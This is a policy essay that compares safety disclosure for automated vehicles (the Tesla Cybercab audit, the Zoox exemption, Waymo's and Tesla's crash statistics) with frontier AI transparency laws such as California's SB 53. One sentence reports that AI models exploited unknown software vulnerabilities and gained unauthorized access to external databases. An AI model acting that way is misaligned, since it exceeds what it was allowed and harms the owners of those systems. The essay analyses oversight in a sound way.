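# What disputes over automated vehicle transparency teach about disclosure rules for frontier AI

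## Two industries that hold the evidence for their own safety claims

Private companies develop automated vehicles and general-purpose AI models, test them, decide that they are safe enough to release and publish some account of why. In the United States, no federal agency approves a car's design before sale, and no federal statute requires a developer to seek approval before releasing a language model. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on the companies for information about the risks.

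The company that makes a safety claim also owns the logs, chooses the tests and earns money if people believe the claim. Even a scrupulous company has to decide which crashes count, which human drivers make a fair comparison and which test results to publish, and an outsider cannot tell whether those choices are fair or merely flattering without seeing what the company left out.

Outsiders can depend on a company to explain even a small accident. In March 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then part of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated bus. The crash surprised experts, many of whom had thought it nearly impossible for a car with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Cruise explained that its software had estimated where the rear of the bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected the lidar data that located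 it correctly. Without Cruise's help, bystanders and police could have documented the collision but not found the fault that caused it.

Five links connect a company's statement to something the public can rely on: claim, evidence, access, check and consequence. The claim is what the company asserts, for instance that its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The evidence is whatever would show whether the claim is true. Here that means crash records, sensor recordings and exposure (the number of miles driven), which is needed to interpret a count of crashes. Access is who outside the company can see the evidence, and in how much detail. In a check, someone with the skill and independence to disagree compares the evidence with the claim. The consequence is what the company stands to lose if the claim fails, such as a permit or the money a recall would cost.

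The same applies to an AI developer that says its newest model gives no real help to a person trying to make a biological weapon. The evidence consists of the testers' questions, the model's answers, their scores and a record of which safeguards were switched on. The public usually gets a summary. An outside evaluator may get some time with the model, and a state attorney general may get nothing unless a law or a lawsuit compels disclosure.

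Strengthening one part of oversight does little for the others. An agency that can impose large fines but can't see the evidence will rarely have grounds to fine anyone. Publishing large amounts of data gives outsiders access, but safety claims still go unchecked if no independent person has the time or training to analyse it.

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some evidence. Publishing crash recordings could violate the privacy of passengers and passers-by. Detailed results from testing a model's knowledge of weapons could help someone build one, and a full account of a security failure could help the next intruder. Competitors would also learn from what either industry disclosed. California's legislators cited public safety when they exempted AI incident reports from the state's public records law, saying that disclosure might compromise the response to an incident. It is hard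 to write a disclosure rule that respects these reasons without letting companies use them to withhold everything.

### Automated driving and its regulators

SAE International, a professional society, defines levels of driving automation from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a system that can drive wherever a person could). For questions of evidence, the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed while a human must supervise at all times. Tesla's Autopilot was for years the best-known example. An automated driving system (ADS), which can be Level 3, 4 or 5, does the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over when the system requests it. The driverless taxis of Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo are Level 4, so nobody on board has to take over, but the cars operate only in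 the places and conditions for which Waymo designed them.

After a Level 2 crash, people often argue first about who was driving. They dispute whether the system was on, whether it had warned the driver, and whether the driver was watching the road. The car's own data may be enough to resolve these questions, and the maker is well placed to read the data first. A crash involving an ADS leaves no supervising driver to blame, but there may also be nobody in the car who can tell an investigator what happened.

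Two federal and two Californian agencies do most of the relevant oversight, and their powers differ considerably. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can order recalls. Manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet the standards, a system called self-certification, and NHTSA does not approve vehicles in advance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it does not regulate and cannot compel companies to follow them.

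California's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company may test or deploy an ADS on the state's public roads. It can also withdraw permission, and in October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits over a crash and what the company had told officials about it. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers as a business, so a robotaxi operator in San Francisco needs permission from both agencies. A carmaker needs neither agency's permission to sell a Level 2 system, even to a million drivers, because the law treats the human as the driver.

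### Frontier developers and the laws that bind them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software or answer questions on almost any subject. American state laws define the term with a numerical threshold. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Later rounds of training on the same model count towards the total. If a frontier developer and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, it is a "large" frontier developer and has heavier duties.

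New York adopted both thresholds in the final text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The core duties in the three states are nearly identical. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do at each threshold. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may include these in a system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that developers commonly publish with a model. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report any "critical safety incident", the statutory term for a short list of grave events, to the state. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which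 California and New York do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act has a wider reach. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act.

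| Law | Who is covered | Start date | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | January 1, 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | January 1, 2027 | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for missing or false disclosure statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected statement |
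| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers placing such models on the EU market; heavier duties above 10^25 operations | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026; models already on the market by August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

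Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois dates, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties. In early December 2026, only the Californian and European duties are in force. New York's legislature first passed fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 cut them to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this cut along with the amendment's other changes.

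California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold. The European maximum is 3% of annual revenue, so a developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million there, but still only $1 million per violation in California. Fines for separate violations can add up, and a public lawsuit by an attorney general would harm a developer in ways that a fine does not. But a fine is the sanction that SB 53 sets for a developer that breaks its disclosure duties, whereas a motor vehicle regulator can take a fleet off the road. The European Commission comes closer to that power, since the AI Act lets it require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

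Two further gaps appear only in the statutory text. First, in both California and New York, only large frontier developers can be fined for missing documents, unreported incidents and false statements. A smaller company that crosses the computing threshold of 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but faces no fine under either act if it does not. Second, a company knows whether it has crossed that threshold, but outsiders can at best estimate it, so they cannot be sure who must disclose. California's legislators evidently saw this difficulty, because they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify who is covered. In New York, the new office will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so outsiders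 will at least be able to see which developers are missing from it.

Congress could still override the state laws but has not. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on December 2 that states were acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. The main attempts to override the state laws over the past year have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which cover nearly everything the three state laws do.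 In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws survive, but she has not released the full revised text.

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues for a single federal rule because companies operating nationwide need one consistent standard and conflicting state requirements burden small businesses most. This is a serious objection to state AI laws in general, but it is weaker against these three, which share their main definitions and put their heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The three laws still differ on reporting deadlines and audits, but companies of that size can manage those differences.

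### Lessons from other industries

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had already looked to older industries for AI disclosure rules in 2024. Its paper *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* drew on healthcare, transportation and cybersecurity. Voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Transportation offered a better model because it had investigative boards that look for root causes. The paper recommended combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. No state has yet created such an agency. The paper also noted that the United States had no significant legislative initiative on AI incident reporting, which changed the following year with SB 53.

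A more influential document came from a group that Governor Gavin Newsom of California convened in September 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took its main case studies from the early internet, tobacco and energy. Tobacco companies had confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while they paid for public statements stressing doubt. Much of what they knew came out through litigation that ended in a settlement in 1998, more than four decades after robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged. The report does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The parallel it draws is structural, in that frontier developers hold the fullest information about their models. It argues that disclosing this information is necessary but insufficient, because a company can distort the picture even when evidence is available.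 Its remedy is "trust but verify", in which the industry contributes its expertise and independent parties confirm its claims.

California's legislators cited the 2025 report in the findings that open SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) is a later study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Scott Singer was a lead writer of both it and the report. The study describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The statute's provisions for verification are less complete than those for company disclosure. Large developers send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models internally, but no clause entitles the office to the underlying test results. The Attorney General can sue over a false statement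 but needs some reason to suspect one, so the law's protection for employees who come forward is important to enforcement.

These documents also come from a small group of people. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and helped write the 2026 study, has since joined the AI developer Anthropic. An adviser on the 2026 study has gone to OpenAI, and one of the study's writers has gone to the Office of Emergency Services. This is a reason to test the documents' conclusions against a record that none of these people compiled, though it does not discredit the work.

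Automated driving can supply such a record, but few people have used it. The 2025 report includes seat belts among its brief success stories. The Daily Herald reported that the House sponsor of the Illinois bill likened AI safeguards to those for automobiles, electricity and air travel, an analogy that supports having rules but doesn't show what they should contain. The closest to a direct comparison is IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by Missy Cummings, an engineer who had served as NHTSA's senior safety adviser. Cummings argues that driving software and language models both work by statistical guessing and fail in ways that are hard to predict. She concludes that companies should not police themselves, and that federal and state transportation departments have too few people who understand the technology well enough to police them. She discusses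 oversight in general but does not examine which disclosure rules worked.

One of her contrasts, that a language model might give you nonsense while a self-driving car can kill you, is now dated. By November 2026, Ziosi's co-authors could cite models that had exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. But the physical difference still affects the evidence. A car that hits a bus leaves visible damage and witnesses on a public street. When a model misbehaves on its developer's own servers, the only trace may be a log that the developer keeps.

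## Self-certification: when the company declares its own product safe

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against NHTSA's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), a numbered series covering brakes, mirrors, lights, crash protection and other equipment. The Vehicle Safety Act requires the standards to be objective, so a test should give the same result whoever runs it. FMVSS 135, for instance, sets the maximum distance a car may take to stop from a given speed.

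The manufacturer must satisfy itself that a vehicle meets every applicable standard, then attach a permanent label certifying this. It may rely on simulation or engineering analysis instead of running NHTSA's own test, but it is responsible if the vehicle later fails. The statute, quoted in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026), prohibits anyone from issuing the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, they have "reason to know the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect". A company can therefore break this rule by avoiding looking for a problem, but not by making an honest mistake despite taking reasonable care.

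NHTSA checks vehicles only after their makers have certified them. It buys and tests some models, and it can demand the maker's data. Condon (2026), in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*, reported for the Associated Press that NHTSA investigates only the certificates it believes might violate federal rules, so most get no such scrutiny. If a vehicle does not comply, the maker must notify owners, fix the fault for free and stop selling affected vehicles. NHTSA can order a recall if the maker refuses. Civil penalties run up to $27,874 per violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series. Each non-compliant vehicle counts as a violation, so a maker reaches the cap at roughly 5,000 vehicles.

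Self-certification works reasonably well for brakes and headlights because NHTSA can buy a car from a dealer and repeat the test without the maker's help.

### Nobody certifies the driving

No federal standard yet covers how well an ADS drives. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* announced a proposed change to FMVSS 135 that would ensure an automated vehicle can physically stop when commanded. But NHTSA is still developing requirements for whether the software gives that command when it should, such as when a child steps into the road. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data and speed up work on the first performance standards for automated vehicles, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

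NHTSA had no standard to apply, so its 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, invited developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments on twelve subjects. These included the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, how it detects and responds to objects, what it does when something fails, how the developer validated it, and how it records crash data. NHTSA did not prescribe tests or figures or approve the documents, and it told companies they did not need to wait for the agency before testing or deploying.

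Waymo, General Motors and others produced readable accounts of their engineering. But a developer could cover all twelve subjects without publishing any failure rates, and readers had no common measure for comparing companies. Developers could also publish late or not at all. Uber issued its first self-assessment in November 2018, months after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB investigated the crash and recommended in 2019 that NHTSA require the self-assessments and evaluate them. NHTSA is now updating its 2017 guidance for the first time, but the guidance is still not binding.

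NHTSA's one federal power over bad driving is to treat it as a safety defect and seek a recall, and it usually has to wait for something to go wrong before it can do so. Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reported that in November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls to improve how its software handles closed freeway lanes and intersections with manual traffic control. By then its cars had driven into active construction zones, and California had barred them from the state's freeways.

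European regulators approve driver-assistance systems like Tesla's before drivers can use them. The Dutch vehicle authority recently cut how far Tesla's Level 2 system may exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10%, according to Auto.cz's *Co nového v Tesle*. No American standard gives NHTSA similar authority to approve these systems in advance.

### The Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi that normally has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that the car met every applicable federal standard and began charging passengers for rides in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation, Audit Query AQ26002, the same day. The opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), estimates the number of vehicles at 1,000, although Tesla had put only a few dozen on the road. NHTSA wanted to examine the process and data behind the certification,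 especially how far it depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply. No crash prompted the audit, and Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* noted that an audit query does not allege misconduct.

On September 10 NHTSA then issued a special order, which compels a company to answer under oath. It contained 21 requests, with answers due by September 30. Asianet Newsable reported that failing to answer fully could cost Tesla up to $27,874 a day, subject to the same $139 million cap. At that rate, the penalty for a single unanswered request would take more than 13 years to reach the cap. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) also mentions up to 15 years in prison for an officer who signs a false response, but the statute allows that sentence only for deliberate deception about defects that have caused death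 or serious injury.

NHTSA asked how Tesla had established compliance with each standard, whether by physical tests, simulation or analysis. Many of the questions concerned equipment that assumes a human driver, such as dashboard warning lights, a display showing the selected gear, or turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. The hardest question to answer concerned FMVSS 135, under which the driver's main brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", because the Cybercab visibly has no such control.

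NHTSA also asked whether the Cybercab could be driven with a temporarily attached steering wheel and pedals, and whether Tesla had counted these controls when it certified the car. If it had, removing them before delivery might break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla has acknowledged that some Cybercabs have manual controls for testing, but that does not show that it relied on them to certify the car.

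Tesla will probably argue that a rule written for human drivers does not apply to a car that never has one. The argument has some merit. NHTSA has proposed removing the foot-brake requirement for vehicles that no human will drive, while keeping the limits on stopping distance. If a pedal serves no purpose in such a car, requiring one adds cost and perhaps confusion without improving safety.

The defence looks weak under present law, though. NHTSA would have little need to remove the requirement for driverless cars if it did not already apply to them. According to Primary Ignition, NHTSA had stated that the maker of a vehicle without a foot-operated brake could not certify it to FMVSS 135. It had also written in a 2022 rule that further changes to the standards would "likely be necessary" before a company could sell a vehicle operated solely by an ADS, unless the company held an exemption,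 which Tesla does not. When NHTSA announced the audit, it confirmed that existing standards remain in force until it finishes rewriting them.

Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* described Tesla's choice as a bet that either its interpretation would survive or Washington would change the rules before the disagreement mattered. Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, had told investors that the company had been "open and honest" with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years and had "a partner there". NHTSA hoped to complete the rule updates in the coming months, but Primary Ignition thought the braking change was unlikely to take effect before 2028.

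Tesla asked NHTSA to extend its deadline to November 20, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Tesla met that deadline, but its public response was one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information" (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). The only substantive document left for the public was a 30-page guide for emergency responders, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*, which relayed a report by the news site Electrek. The guide describes the roads and weather in which the Cybercab operates and how a firefighter can move one using the touchscreen, but it does not explain how a car without a brake pedal meets a standard that requires one.

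Some of the withheld material may deserve protection. Test methods and control designs would help a rival building the same kind of vehicle, and NHTSA, which has to judge the certificate, can see them. Tesla's legal argument that a standard does not apply seems harder to justify as a trade secret. Other carmakers must obey the same standard, so they need to know whether that argument is acceptable. NHTSA's chief counsel will decide how much stays confidential.

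Tesla kept expanding in the meantime. Texas had 319 registered Cybercabs by mid-October, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Climbs Overnight As Cybercab Eyes Dallas*. In November Tesla began carrying passengers in Dallas and invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990. Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants To Sell You A Cybercab* (2026) argued that Tesla should not offer the car for sale while NHTSA was still deciding whether it was legal. By early December NHTSA had published no ruling on either the certificate or the confidentiality request.

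A finding that Tesla falsely certified 1,000 vehicles could bring a maximum penalty of about $28 million. Recalling the vehicles could cost more, because a software update cannot add a brake pedal. But the longer a decision takes, the more passengers and owners it will affect, and the more likely a new standard is to arrive first.

### What Zoox accepted instead

Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had already tried Tesla's approach. In July 2022 it self-certified its vehicle, which has no manual controls, and NHTSA opened an investigation. In December 2024 NHTSA issued an inspection report listing multiple apparent failures to comply, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025). Zoox gave up its claim of compliance and applied for an exemption in August 2025. NHTSA asked for public comment in March 2026 and granted the exemption that July, four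 years after the original certification.

Zoox may now deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. WardsAuto reported that Tesla has told shareholders its Texas factory can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year. At that rate, the annual limit would amount to about a week's production. This alone gives Tesla a strong commercial reason to insist that it already complies.

An applicant for an exemption must also submit test results and technical details showing that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as compliant vehicles. The terms of Zoox's exemption cover more than missing equipment. NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations" that may expand as the company's driving technology matures. This gives NHTSA some continuing control over how Zoox operates its ADS, which no standard provides.

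Zoox had to argue that its vehicle was safe because it admitted that the vehicle broke the rules. Tesla claimed full compliance, so it did not have to make that case to the public. A company that expects NHTSA to be slow has good reason to certify its vehicle even if its case for compliance is weak. The same is true of a company with a safe but unusual design, since four years is a long time to keep a useful vehicle out of commercial service over rules that NHTSA considers outdated.

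### Frontier developers write the standard too

Under vehicle law, NHTSA writes the safety standard and the carmaker certifies that its vehicles meet it. A frontier developer does both. It decides which capabilities would be dangerous in its safety framework, designs and runs the tests, and announces whether a model has crossed a threshold.

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it could, among other things, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. This is much harder to check than a brake pedal, because someone has to decide how many systems are "many", how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened", and how hard testers should try to get the model's best performance.

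When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as "High", one level below "Critical". In August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first Critical model, and it began a limited release two days later. The general version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities.

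The declaration counts in favour of self-assessment, because OpenAI reached a conclusion that restricted its own product. A company can also improve its reputation by announcing that its model is dangerously capable, but OpenAI need not have accepted the restrictions if reputation were all that mattered. Still, the declaration did not settle whether Astra was safe to release. That depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, which OpenAI also judged.

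In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, since helping a capable group with a known weapon is different from helping it create a new one. But Anthropic both set the threshold and decided that its own model had not crossed it.

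A developer can change its commitments as well as interpret them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a developer that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

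SB 53 turns some of these commitments into legal duties for large frontier developers. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must also cover safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. SB 53 does not set the thresholds or the tests. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

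The Act also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which is close to the reasonable-care test for a vehicle certificate. Under both tests, a company can be wrong without breaking the law, but it cannot ignore evidence that it is wrong.

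Tesla must be truthful about whether its car meets NHTSA's braking standard, whereas a frontier AI developer must be truthful about whether it followed a document that it wrote and can rewrite. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Its pause pledge was in the voluntary policy, so SB 53 did not oblige Anthropic to keep it. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would have let Anthropic remove it, provided it published its reasons.

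### Does a company's own standard weaken the check?

SB 53 requires developers to comply with the frameworks they write, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by writing a vague one. A developer that promises to run a particular test before every release can break the Act by skipping it once, while one that promises only to "consider appropriate testing" can hardly break it. Tesla cannot reduce its legal risk this way because it cannot reword FMVSS 135, the braking standard.

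Outsiders also have trouble repeating the test. NHTSA can obtain a car and measure its stopping distance. Members of the public can buy access to a model, but usually only with its safeguards on, and a capability threshold often depends on what the model can do with them off. These are strong reasons to think SB 53 is weaker than vehicle self-certification, at least for equipment that a federal standard covers.

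Federal law, however, does not require an automated driving system's skill to be certified in advance, nor does it require published thresholds or a safety self-assessment. California requires more advance explanation from a large AI developer than federal law requires from a driverless car's maker about how the car drives.

| | Vehicle equipment | Automated driving, under federal law | Frontier models, under SB 53 |
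|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | NHTSA | Nobody yet | The developer |
| What must the company declare before or at release? | That the vehicle meets every applicable standard | Nothing about driving skill | A transparency report; for a large developer, also its framework and summaries of its risk assessments |
| Who can change the standard? | NHTSA, normally after public comment | No standard to change | The developer, which must publish its reasons |
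| What can the authority do about a dangerous product? | Order a recall | Order a recall for a safety defect | Seek fines for breaches of the Act; it provides no recall power |

SB 53 is weaker than the vehicle equipment rules but, before release, stronger than federal law on automated driving. After release, federal law is stronger, because NHTSA can order a recall for a dangerous defect even if the manufacturer kept every promise it made.

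Defenders of SB 53 can reply that fixed standards would be outdated within months. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and others, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late may leave society exposed. The Act is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. Vehicle regulation supports this argument, since rules that assumed a human driver became an obstacle to vehicles without one, and NHTSA is still trying to change them. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months, less time than Zoox spent waiting for a decision on its application. Detailed cyber tests written into law in February might have been outdated by September.

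The braking standard's requirement for a foot pedal became outdated because it specified how a driver should operate the brakes, but its limit on stopping distance still makes sense for a car without a driver. AI law could likewise set requirements that don't depend on a particular model or benchmark. It could let developers choose their tests but require them to state the threshold before testing begins, report whether safeguards were on or off, and explain any difference between the results and the conclusion.

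The speed of AI development also does not justify every change a developer might make. It is a good reason to replace a test that has become too easy, but not, by itself, to make a commitment depend on a competitor's progress. Anthropic's argument about rivals may be sound, but it concerns competition, and better testing would not address it.

The exemption process is a more demanding model for such changes. Zoox could depart from a federal standard only by showing that its vehicle would be at least as safe overall, and it had to accept a limit on the number of vehicles. Under SB 53, a developer that weakens its framework must give reasons but need not show that the new version protects people equally well. Lawmakers could ask for that evidence without making every amendment wait for approval, which would avoid a delay as long as Zoox's. Someone outside the company would still have to judge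 the evidence, and in Illinois the yearly audits due from 2028 may be a place to start.

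## Selective publication: choosing which safety numbers to show

A company can give a misleading picture of its safety without publishing a false number. It can count one kind of crash and ignore another, compare its new cars with other people's old ones, do most of its driving on easy roads, or report an average that mixes its latest software with versions it has replaced.

Honest analysts can get some of these choices wrong too. American police reports for 2022 recorded about 5.9 million crashes over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes per million miles. Those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, which gives 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Compared with 1.9, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would appear to crash almost 80% more often. Waymo explains this mistake on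 the web page where it publishes its own record.

### Waymo's crash data

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
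| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Anyone can download Waymo's mileage in each city, the federal report number of every crash it counted, and the benchmark calculations. A critic who thinks Waymo miscategorized a crash can therefore look it up and object. When Waymo changes its data or methods, it explains the change in release notes that link to the earlier versions, as it did in September 2025 (Waymo, 2025).

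The benchmark matters because the human injury rate that Waymo uses for San Francisco is more than three times the rate for Phoenix. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million rider-only miles, matched vehicle types, road types and locations. Scanlon works for Waymo, so peer review and the downloadable data are the main checks on the company's assessment of its own safety.

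Waymo also adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward, because NHTSA estimates that people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison also shows an 82% reduction but has no such adjustment, so Waymo's advantage does not depend on adjusting the human rate.

Other choices are more open to dispute. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, and a passenger might reasonably want to know how Waymo compares with a sober driver in a new car. Waymo replies that nobody publishes the miles driven by sober drivers, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. It points to research with the insurer Swiss Re that compared Waymo's injury and damage claims with those of drivers in the latest vehicles. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its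 car, even if its car may have contributed. Police data omit vehicles that were not touched too, so the comparison is consistent, but if a robotaxi made two other cars collide, the crash would not appear in the table.

The comparison covers surface streets only, so it could neither support nor rebut California's decision to bar Waymo from the state's freeways.

*A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, Aleksandar Bauranov's summer 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues more broadly that "fewer crashes than human drivers" can hide failures specific to machines. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year, and robotaxis have repeatedly kept moving after hitting something. Injury rates do not include bus violations in which nobody was hurt. Bauranov also notes that companies publish only limited accounts of individual accidents.

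Waymo accepts part of this. It says its crash statistics do not establish whether its cars are safe enough, and that it makes that decision before release using a "safety case", a structured argument with supporting evidence. Outsiders can check the crash statistics much more easily than they can check that decision.

### Tesla's claims for supervised driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so its crash record reflects both the software and the person supervising it. In July 2025, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said that a car using FSD was ten times safer. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2026), found that much of that claim came from comparing Tesla crashes in which an airbag deployed with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many vehicles are towed after crashes too mild to set off an airbag.

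The federal data included airbag crashes as well. When Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, compared only airbag crashes for both groups, Tesla's advantage fell from ten times to about three times. The comparison had other flaws, so he did not conclude that FSD was three times safer. Teslas average 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for American vehicles in general, and newer cars of most makes have automatic braking and other features that prevent crashes.

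In November 2025, Tesla revised its method to exclude miles driven on Autopilot, its older system intended for highways, and to show highway and non-highway driving separately. It still compared airbag crashes with crashes in which a vehicle was towed, and claimed that FSD was seven times safer than the average driver.

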